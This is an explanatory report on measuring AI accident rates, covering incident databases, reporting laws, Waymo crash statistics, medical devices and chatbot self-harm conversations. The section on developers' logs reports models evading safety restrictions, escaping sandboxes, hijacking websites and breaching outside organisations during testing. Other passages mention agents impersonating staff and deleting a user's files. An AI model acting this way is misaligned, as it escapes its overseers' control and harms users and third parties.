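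The OECD's monitor gathers its entries from news articles. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses "incident" only for actual harm, and the monitor lists potential harm separately as a "hazard". The AI Incident Database counts both harm and near harm as incidents, so a near miss would be an incident there but not in the OECD's monitor.

AI writes the OECD monitor's explanations of its labels, and the monitor's standards can be loose. It labels one claim of job losses an incident, even though the explanation on the OECD site describes the claim as anonymous and unverified. It also includes a study in which agents in a simulation developed their own shorthand, whereas the AI Incident Database normally excludes events confined to tests. Broad inclusion also helps the monitor capture small accidents with general-purpose systems. In November 2026, it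 recorded one in which Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes and syllabus.

A third source, the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), takes its reports from the AI Incident Database and uses language models to classify them, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Adding the two totals would therefore count the same events twice.

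Other collections each cover one kind of event. The Loss of Control Observatory searches posts on X for accounts of AI systems escaping their users' control, so it depends on users noticing the behaviour and posting about it. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, lists court cases involving filings with invented citations. Those errors are unusually easy to find, because opposing lawyers check citations and judges write down what went wrong. If a chatbot gives a tenant equally bad advice about a lease, there may be no record of it.

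### Totals and trends

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. These figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

The database has continued to grow in 2026. Daniel Atherton's quarterly roundups list its new numbered entries. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers entries 1153 to 1253, and later roundups continue the sequence.

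| Period | New entry numbers |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | about 210 |

The second and fourth figures are from Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026. The third follows from the gap between them. The last runs up to incident number 1828, the highest on the AI Incident Database's home page on 16 November, and covers three and a half months rather than three. That number is not the size of the database, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicate entries. The table groups entries by when editors added them, which can be long after the events.

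The OECD's monitor is much larger. It counted 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security, and had recently averaged more than 300 a month. Its combined total of incidents and hazards rose from about 17,048 in mid-September to about 19,027 by mid-November. However, the OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so some of the growth in its count may reflect an increase in articles about AI.

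Abraham and colleagues list three things that can change the number of entries. Written as a formula:

Entries = uses × harmful events per use × share of those events recorded

The 55% rise in entries between 2024 and 2025 could reflect either a fall or a rise in harm per use. If the number of uses doubled and editors and journalists recorded the same share of harmful events in both years, harm per use would have fallen by 22%. If uses doubled but they recorded only half as large a share in 2025, because AI mishaps had become less newsworthy, harm per use would have risen by 55%.

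### What one entry stands for

Many of the entries are cases of misuse, not accidents. One analysis of 346 incidents from 2025 classed 179, or 52%, as deepfake impersonations, in which somebody uses AI to imitate a real person's face or voice. Some of the other 167 were probably misuse too. Abraham and colleagues found 296 deepfake incidents in the database between 2017 and September 2025, about a quarter of its entries at the time.

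Deepfake incidents are also reported sooner than other events. Those since 2021 were reported an average of 17 days after they happened, compared with 170 days for self-driving car incidents, although the self-driving figure covers a longer period. Counts for recent months may therefore overstate misuse relative to accidents until the slower reports arrive.

The five entries on the database's home page on 16 November 2026 show how much one entry can differ from the next:

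| Event | Accident or misuse | System, as the home page describes it |
|---|---|---|
| A safety-testing firm's agents tried to exploit another organisation's website and impersonated staff | Accident, if the testers did not intend it | Publicly available frontier models |
| A video falsely showed a Slovenian surgeon promoting a parasite remedy | Misuse | Artificial intelligence |
| A self-driving bus in Japan hit a stone wall | Accident | a2z ROii, a named bus |
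| A radiology research project in New York reportedly used patient data without authorisation | Unclear | AI tools |
| A romance scam in Taiwan allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people | Misuse | Voice-changing software |

The bus collision, which injured nobody, and the scam, which allegedly cost its victims at least $28 million, each count as one entry. The entry about the safety-testing firm covers three separate events.

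Atherton and McGregor let editors record a large campaign as one incident and also create separate entries for any parts that are useful to look up on their own. This helps readers find a particular case, but it means that a statistician who counts entries may count one event twice and thousands of others as one.

The database is also a poor guide to how much harm incidents cause. Abraham and colleagues tried to weight 75 incidents involving self-driving and driver-assistance systems by severity, using ratings already in the database. Those ratings put 96% of the incidents in the two lowest categories and none in the highest, even though some of the crashes had killed people. The field they used rates an event's importance to national security, which is a poor measure of how badly people were hurt.

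### Sorting entries by type of system

Comparing general-purpose systems with narrow tools would require sorting the entries into those two groups, and the available classifications only partly help. One classification in MIT's tracker records whether a harm was intentional, which helps separate accidents from misuse. MIT ran a pilot comparing eight language models with expert reviewers to test how consistently a model could do this kind of sorting.

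The AI Incident Database has a field for the systems involved in an incident. In October 2026 its editors expanded the list of labels to cover agents and AI coding assistants in more detail. A researcher could use those labels to find many accidents with general-purpose systems, but the label "chatbot" could mean ChatGPT or an insurer's chatbot that only answers questions about policies. Editors also don't have to research the systems in older entries, so a count based on the new labels might show accidents with agents rising sharply partly because nobody had labelled the earlier ones.

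The source often doesn't identify the system. An entry in the database doesn't need the exact model's name as long as AI was clearly involved, and editors are instructed not to guess the model from a company's business relationships. In the first case in the table, agents targeted the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, which did not name any model or developer because it had not independently verified which were involved.

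Even a moderate number of unidentified systems can leave the comparison uncertain. Suppose that of 100 recorded accidents, 50 involved general-purpose systems, 20 involved narrow tools and 30 involved systems nobody can identify. The general-purpose share could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Differences in reporting add to the uncertainty. An error by a famous chatbot is likely to make a better news story than the same error by an obscure benefits program, so equal numbers of database entries could reflect very different numbers of accidents.

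### A test against compulsory crash reports

News-based records of AI incidents can rarely be compared with more complete ones, but Abraham and colleagues were able to do this for self-driving cars in California. Companies testing these cars in the state must report each collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, even if the collision never makes the news. They must also report how many miles their cars drive autonomously. The researchers compared the monthly collision reports with entries in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

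The two series had a correlation of only 0.123. Late news coverage did not explain the mismatch, since shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and direction of risk. They did this separately for the two series. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

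Kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The news-based record also got an important event backwards. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state's records then fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, the measured risk rose slightly over the following six months, because the suspension attracted so much press coverage. (The rise was not statistically significant.)

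Some of the disagreement comes from the design of the test. The database had no entries in 54% of the months, while the state had at least one collision in every month, so the phases could have matched in at most 46% of months. The database also never had more than four entries in a month, so random variation would have kept the correlation well below 1 even if journalists had picked crashes at random. It also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. The paper gives the period as 85 months, but its stated dates span only 74, so the exact figures may not be reliable. The database is still not a good substitute for the state's reports, but the test cannot show how much of the mismatch comes from news judgement.

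The researchers also calculated a rate per mile, though not a true crash rate, by dividing 39 database entries by the 23.4 million miles that self-driving cars covered in California between December 2020 and November 2024. Some of the incidents happened outside California. The monthly number of entries stayed roughly flat, while entries per million miles fell by an average of 0.023 each month. Over four years, that would be a large improvement, a fall of about 1.1 compared with an average of 1.67. But the p-value was 0.274, meaning that if the rate had not changed, a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time.

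Abraham and colleagues conclude that incident counts without information about use will probably lead people to mistake the growing use of AI for growing danger. The flat count and falling rate are consistent with that conclusion but too uncertain to prove it.

The entries were more useful when the researchers read them individually. From the places and companies named, they could identify when Waymo's cars first had an incident in California, when Cruise expanded there and when Cruise withdrew. These events changed the number of cars on the road and therefore the risk. But the researchers already knew the industry's history, so doing the same with a new technology would be harder.

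### What developers find in their own logs

AI companies can see events that never reach a journalist. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, according to unnamed sources quoted in a report for the news site Axios (Mills, 2026). An incident here meant that a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting around safety restrictions, setting up message boards, hijacking websites or escaping a sandbox (a closed environment for testing software).

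Very few of these incidents may be accidents. The total includes failed and successful attempts, and it covers real use and internal testing, including some tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, but some recent ones did. In one, OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

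The large total partly reflects the amount of testing. Mills's sources said companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. If a company ran 400,000 tests and a model misbehaved in 5% of them, that would produce 20,000 incidents before anyone outside the company had used the model.

Two figures from Anthropic show how much the definition matters. In one set of tests, its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs, but Anthropic had designed the tasks to be impossible to complete without escaping. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic also reviewed more than 141,000 runs for cases where models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed tests. It found the three breaches of outside organisations already described, or about one in 47,000 runs. The first rate is about 700 times the second, and neither applies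 to ordinary use.

A major advantage of developers' logs over news-based databases is that the company knows how many runs it examined. However, logs contain less information about consequences. A log may show that an agent deleted a file, but not whether the user had a copy or lost a week's work. Outsiders also have to trust the company's choice of what to look for and what to publish.

### What the law requires companies to report

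New laws could improve the record by making some reports compulsory. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, which include software used in recruitment and access to public benefits. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose models.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom, and how soon |
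|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The national authority where the incident happened, normally within 15 days |
| SB 53, California | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
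| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | A state oversight office, within 72 hours |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Article 73 will take longer to produce many reports because the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

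The public will see little of this information. The EU law does not require authorities to publish individual reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. New York's oversight office is also due to issue annual reports.

The thresholds are high enough that the deletion of PocketOS's database would not have qualified. In the EU, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. In California, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way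 that makes a catastrophe more likely.

The two state laws mostly don't cover narrow tools. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers some of them, but the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only follow rules written by people. A scheme like Robodebt could therefore harm hundreds of thousands of people without producing a report under the Act.

Matias and Zhang raise further problems with New York's law. It covers models mainly according to the resources needed to train them, but the danger from an agent also depends on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. Developers can't watch what happens when people download a model and run it on their own computers, so they may have nothing to report. The law also gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Matias and Zhang want the other companies involved in deploying a model to report too, with common standards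 and a cheaper way to file reports. Abraham and colleagues would extend the EU's Article 73 to all types of incident and give companies some legal protection when they disclose near misses.

More complete reports would still not produce accident rates, because none of these laws requires companies to report how often people used the system. California's rules for self-driving cars, by contrast, require companies to report miles driven as well as collisions.

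## Where can accident rates be measured, and what do they show?

An accident rate needs a count of harm and a count of exposure, and few kinds of AI system have both. Driverless taxis do, because companies must report their crashes and one company publishes its mileage. For AI medical devices, regulators collect reports of harm but rarely know how often the devices are used. For chatbots, there are estimates of use but almost no counts of injuries.

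### Driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its software is a narrow tool because it only drives. Unlike Autopilot's, its safety doesn't depend on a driver staying alert, although staff can advise a car remotely when it meets something unusual.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with an estimate of what human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

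| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car (or the human driver's own) | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

These rates count every crash a car was involved in, whoever was at fault. They amount to about 180 injury crashes over the miles Waymo drove, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. For serious injuries and deaths, the numbers are about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers.

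The human figures come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, which are 32% of injury crashes by a government estimate. Without this increase, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

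The reported reduction in crashes can depend more on the human benchmark than on the car's own crash rate. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but its estimate for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo therefore reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and a 65% reduction in Los Angeles.

The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report that says so, and lists the severity as unknown until the report arrives. Three more serious crashes would double Waymo's rate, but it would still be about 90% below the human rate.

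### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the reports that companies had to file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. IIHS then excluded events that were not crashes, were not on public roads or happened while a person was driving.

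The remaining 736 crashes were still not comparable with police records, because companies had to report even very minor crashes and ordinary drivers do not. The three researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and at least two of them had to agree. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of the crashes.

Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but that result is based on two crashes.

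For crashes with injuries, the two studies arrive at nearly the same reduction from very different rates:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

Teoh and colleagues left out crashes too minor for a police report and did not adjust for injuries that human drivers failed to report, so both of their rates are lower. Nobody knew whether anyone was hurt in seven of their Waymo crashes. Including crashes of unknown severity in both the Waymo and human rates reduces the difference to about 75%. The two methods have different weaknesses but agree, which is good evidence that the reduction is real.

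However, the two studies are not fully independent, because both use crash reports that Waymo filed and mileage that Waymo measured. Lin and colleagues describe this as a general problem with deployed AI systems, since the company that runs a system usually has the best data about it and an interest in the result. They ask companies to disclose their methods so that others can repeat the work, but they don't treat the evidence as invalid. Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage for download.

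### What the driverless rates leave out

Driverless cars' crash rates can be compared with human drivers' for only one company, Waymo, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Of the 159 crashes that the researchers thought a person might have reported, Waymo had 89 and Cruise had 50, but without Cruise's mileage nobody can tell which company's cars crashed more often. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), an NHTSA presentation based on the same crash reports, offers descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims.

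Companies that are confident in their record have more reason to publish their mileage, so Waymo's rates may be better than those of the industry as a whole.

They also apply only to the conditions Waymo drives in. The cities in the comparison get little snow, and both studies exclude freeways. Waymo combines all versions of its software into one rate, so a new version could be somewhat worse for a while without changing the total much. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues think this is a fair way to compare robotaxis with actual driving, but a lower rate than the average driver's does not prove that a car is as safe as it could be.

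Empty cars explain part of the reduction in injuries. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. Of those 31 crashes, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. But empty cars cannot explain the airbag figures, because Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

Waymo announced in September that at least 841 people had avoided injuries because of its cars. That number is the difference between the approximately 1,020 injury crashes expected from human drivers over the same miles and the 180 involving Waymo's cars, assuming one injured person per crash. It also assumes that people would otherwise have driven all those miles. Some passengers would have taken a train or stayed at home, and robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. If human driving would have covered only half the miles, the cars prevented about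 330 injury crashes. They increased the number of injury crashes only if less than about 18% of their miles replaced human driving.

Some accidents involve no crash. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026) draw on their safety work at the ride-hailing company Lyft to argue that a ride can go badly wrong even if the car hits nothing. For example, a self-driving car might leave a passenger on an unlit road late at night. Human taxi drivers make such mistakes too, and nobody has comparable counts for self-driving cars or human drivers.

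### Why deaths take so many more miles

The rarer an accident is, the more exposure it takes to measure its rate. RAND, an American research organisation, worked this out for self-driving cars in 2016. In 2013, US drivers had 77 reported injuries and about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule used earlier for clean tests, which puts the highest plausible failure rate at 3/n, gives the distance that a fleet must cover without a single event to show that it is no worse than people:

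Injuries: 3 ÷ 0.00000077 ≈ 3.9 million miles

Deaths: 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The second figure matches the one in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade report on RAND's work. Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far. But the rule applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo does not publish a separate death rate. It counts deaths together with serious injuries, and says it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a difference in deaths alone.

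The IIHS data show how uncertain a death rate would be. On the city streets in that study, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six over their total distance. If they had been involved in three, their rate would be half the human rate, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance. Only zero or one would be convincing evidence that Waymo's cars were safer.

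Smaller improvements take much longer to prove. If human drivers would have caused E deaths, a fleet that is 20% safer should cause 0.8E, give or take chance variation of about √(0.8E). For the gap of 0.2E to stand out with 95% confidence:

0.2E ≥ 1.645 × √(0.8E), so E ≥ 54

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 54 deaths correspond to about 5 billion miles, or 18 times what Waymo has driven.

Companies can get earlier evidence from simulations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they cover only crashes that people caused, so they cannot show the kinds of fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

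### AI medical devices

AI medical devices are mostly narrow tools, such as software that looks for strokes on brain scans. In the US, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have contributed to, and about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

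*A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) searched the FDA's adverse event database for reports on AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. It found 943 reports, nearly all of them about a handful of devices. The other devices may be very safe, but it is equally possible that few people use them or that nobody recognises their errors as something to report. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the software also missed may not learn of it for years, and may then blame the scan or the disease.

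Recalls have a clearer definition. Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices (about 6%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common reason. The 6% is a rate per product, which may interest a hospital choosing a supplier, but it doesn't measure how often patients are harmed. A recall may follow a fault that somebody caught before it hurt anyone.

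The FDA warns against using its reports of harm to calculate rates or compare devices, partly because it doesn't know how often people use each device. Hospitals record every scan they take, so much of the missing information exists. But it is spread across thousands of separate systems, and nobody is required to combine it with the reports of harm.

### Conversations about suicide and self-harm

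The most careful attempt at a rate for general-purpose systems concerns one dangerous kind of conversation. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many conversations between US users and chatbots about suicide or self-harm ended with the chatbot encouraging the person, or failing to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | about 4 million | about 12 million | 3 times as many |
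| Bad responses | about 2.4 million | about 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Bad responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | down by almost half |

No company publishes either count, so both are estimated from other figures. The January 2024 estimate starts with ChatGPT's 140 million weekly users. About 18% of them, or about 25 million, were in the US. ChatGPT had about 75% of the web traffic to the main AI platforms, so scaling up to all chatbots gives about 34 million US users. The same method gives 243 million for December 2025.

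OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues apply that percentage to every week of both years and to every provider. Based on OpenAI's grades of its own models' answers, they take the rate of bad responses in these conversations to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, when GPT-5 had just replaced GPT-4o, and 8% from October, after a further update.

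Each step could be wrong. The 0.15% is a share of users, and one person may have several such conversations in a week. People may use Gemini or a companion app such as Character.AI differently from ChatGPT, and those products may answer differently. Any such differences would matter more by the end of the two years, because OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60%.

The grades are probably the weakest part of these estimates. OpenAI graded its models on conversations that it had selected as challenging, so the models probably did better in ordinary ones. If the true shares of bad responses were a tenth of the estimates, there would have been 240,000 bad responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The rate would still have fallen by almost half, because the estimates for both years would be too high by the same factor. But if GPT-5 improved mainly on the hard cases that OpenAI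 tests, the real fall was smaller.

The researchers had no grades for the models in use before GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is an assumption. All of the estimated improvement comes after July 2025. Their monthly assumptions imply about 30,000 bad responses a week in January 2024 and roughly 150,000 a week by July 2025, as use grew and the rate stayed at 60%. By December the number was back to about 30,000, with seven times as many users as at the start. This fall is not visible in the annual totals, because the total for 2025 was still higher than for 2024.

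Mengesha and colleagues class the trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing but harm per use is falling. To test this, they simulated many combinations of errors, assuming that each estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each estimate of exposure by a factor of 1.5. "Mitigating" received a weight of 58.6% and "escalating", where harm per use is rising, received 9.8%, while the remaining 31.6% was unclassifiable. These weights depend on the error factors they chose, and would be less favourable if the figures for other providers were further off than they assumed.

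Most people who receive a bad response will not hurt themselves, and some who do would have done so anyway. Calculating an accident rate from bad responses therefore requires knowing how often they change what a person does. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries about individual people for 2024 and six for 2025. Dividing those counts by millions of conversations would produce a rate that is far too low, because a family may never find the conversation or tell a reporter about it.

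The estimate also leaves out people helped by a good response, although Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis must consider net harm. Someone who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning might otherwise have called a helpline or talked to nobody.

### Errors per consultation, court filing and software change

Field trials supply the missing comparison by measuring the same work with and without AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Some of the clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. The tool read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal based on how serious any problem it found was. The clinicians decided how to respond.

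Independent doctors then graded a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The clinicians did the work and the AI checked it, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. A false alarm took the clinician a moment to consider, whereas an error in a treatment plan written by an AI system could have reached the patient.

The reduction in errors did not clearly improve patients' health. Among patients contacted afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors graded written notes, so part of the improvement may have been in what clinicians wrote down rather than in the care they gave. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, ran the study with Penda. Even so, the study is some of the best evidence that a general-purpose model can lower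 the error rate in ordinary work when its developers confine it to one job.

Narrow tools have also been tested in trials of this kind. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI software that reads mammograms. Over two years, it counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which the first screening had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be chance, but the trial gives good reason to think that using the software did not make screening less safe, even though radiologists had 44% fewer images to read.

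Outside medicine, either the number of errors or the number of uses is usually missing. Damien Charlotin's list of court cases with invented citations gives a count of errors, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Dividing by all filings would make AI look safer simply because many people don't use it. At software companies, the missing number is the count of errors. He et al. had a full count of pull requests but no count of the service failures they caused.

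### Can any of these figures be compared?

None of these figures allows a direct comparison of general-purpose systems and narrow tools:

| System | Kind | What counts as harm | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | Narrow | Crash with an injury | 0.67 per million miles | 3.77 |
| Mammogram software in Sweden | Narrow | Cancer found between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 women | 1.76 |
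| GPT-4o in Nairobi clinics | General-purpose model, confined to one job | Diagnostic error in the notes | 16% fewer than without AI | – |
| Chatbots in the US, 2025 | General-purpose | Bad response about self-harm | 33% of conversations | Unknown |

The last column's figures of 82% for driving software and 16% for a general-purpose model in a clinic can't be compared directly as reductions in accidents. A robotaxi replaces the driver, whereas the tool in Nairobi advised a clinician who could ignore it. The two medical trials look more alike, but one counted cancers and the other counted mistakes in notes, in different countries and with different patients.

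Lin and colleagues say that before two deployed systems are compared, the outcome, the measure of exposure, the operating domain, the data collection method and the standard of comparison must all fit the claim. The table meets none of these conditions. A comparison that met them would need a narrow tool and a general-purpose system to do the same task in the same place, with the same definition of harm.

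A hospital group could arrange this. Suppose it uses a narrow program to sort patients' messages by urgency and wants to try a general-purpose model. It could assign each message to one of the two at random and record, for each message:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The task, and the version of the system | A good average can hide a dangerous task or a bad update |
| Whether a person reviewed the result before anyone acted on it | Otherwise careful staff make an unreliable system look safe |
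| What happened to the patient, and how serious it was | An error that costs a phone call should not count the same as one that costs a life |
| How the hospital would have handled the message before | The accident rate of the old method shows whether either system reduces harm |

The number of messages the hospital would need depends on how rare accidents are. If the two systems had accident rates of 2 and 4 per 10,000 messages, it would need about 120,000 messages for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 2 and 4 per million, it would need about 12 million for each.

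Such a trial would show which system sorts messages more safely. To count the accidents that come from the general-purpose model's wider range of uses, the hospital would have to keep recording every task staff gave the model after the trial, including tasks nobody had done before.

For chatbots that people use at home, different organisations hold the counts of use and of harm. OpenAI knows how many people asked about a medicine but not which of them fell ill, and the hospitals that treat them rarely ask whether a chatbot had advised them. A survey could link the two counts by asking a random sample of consenting users, a month later, what they did and what happened. Some would not reply, and those who came to serious harm might be the least likely to. Emergency departments could fill part of that gap by asking patients whether they had followed advice from an AI system, as they do about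 medicines.
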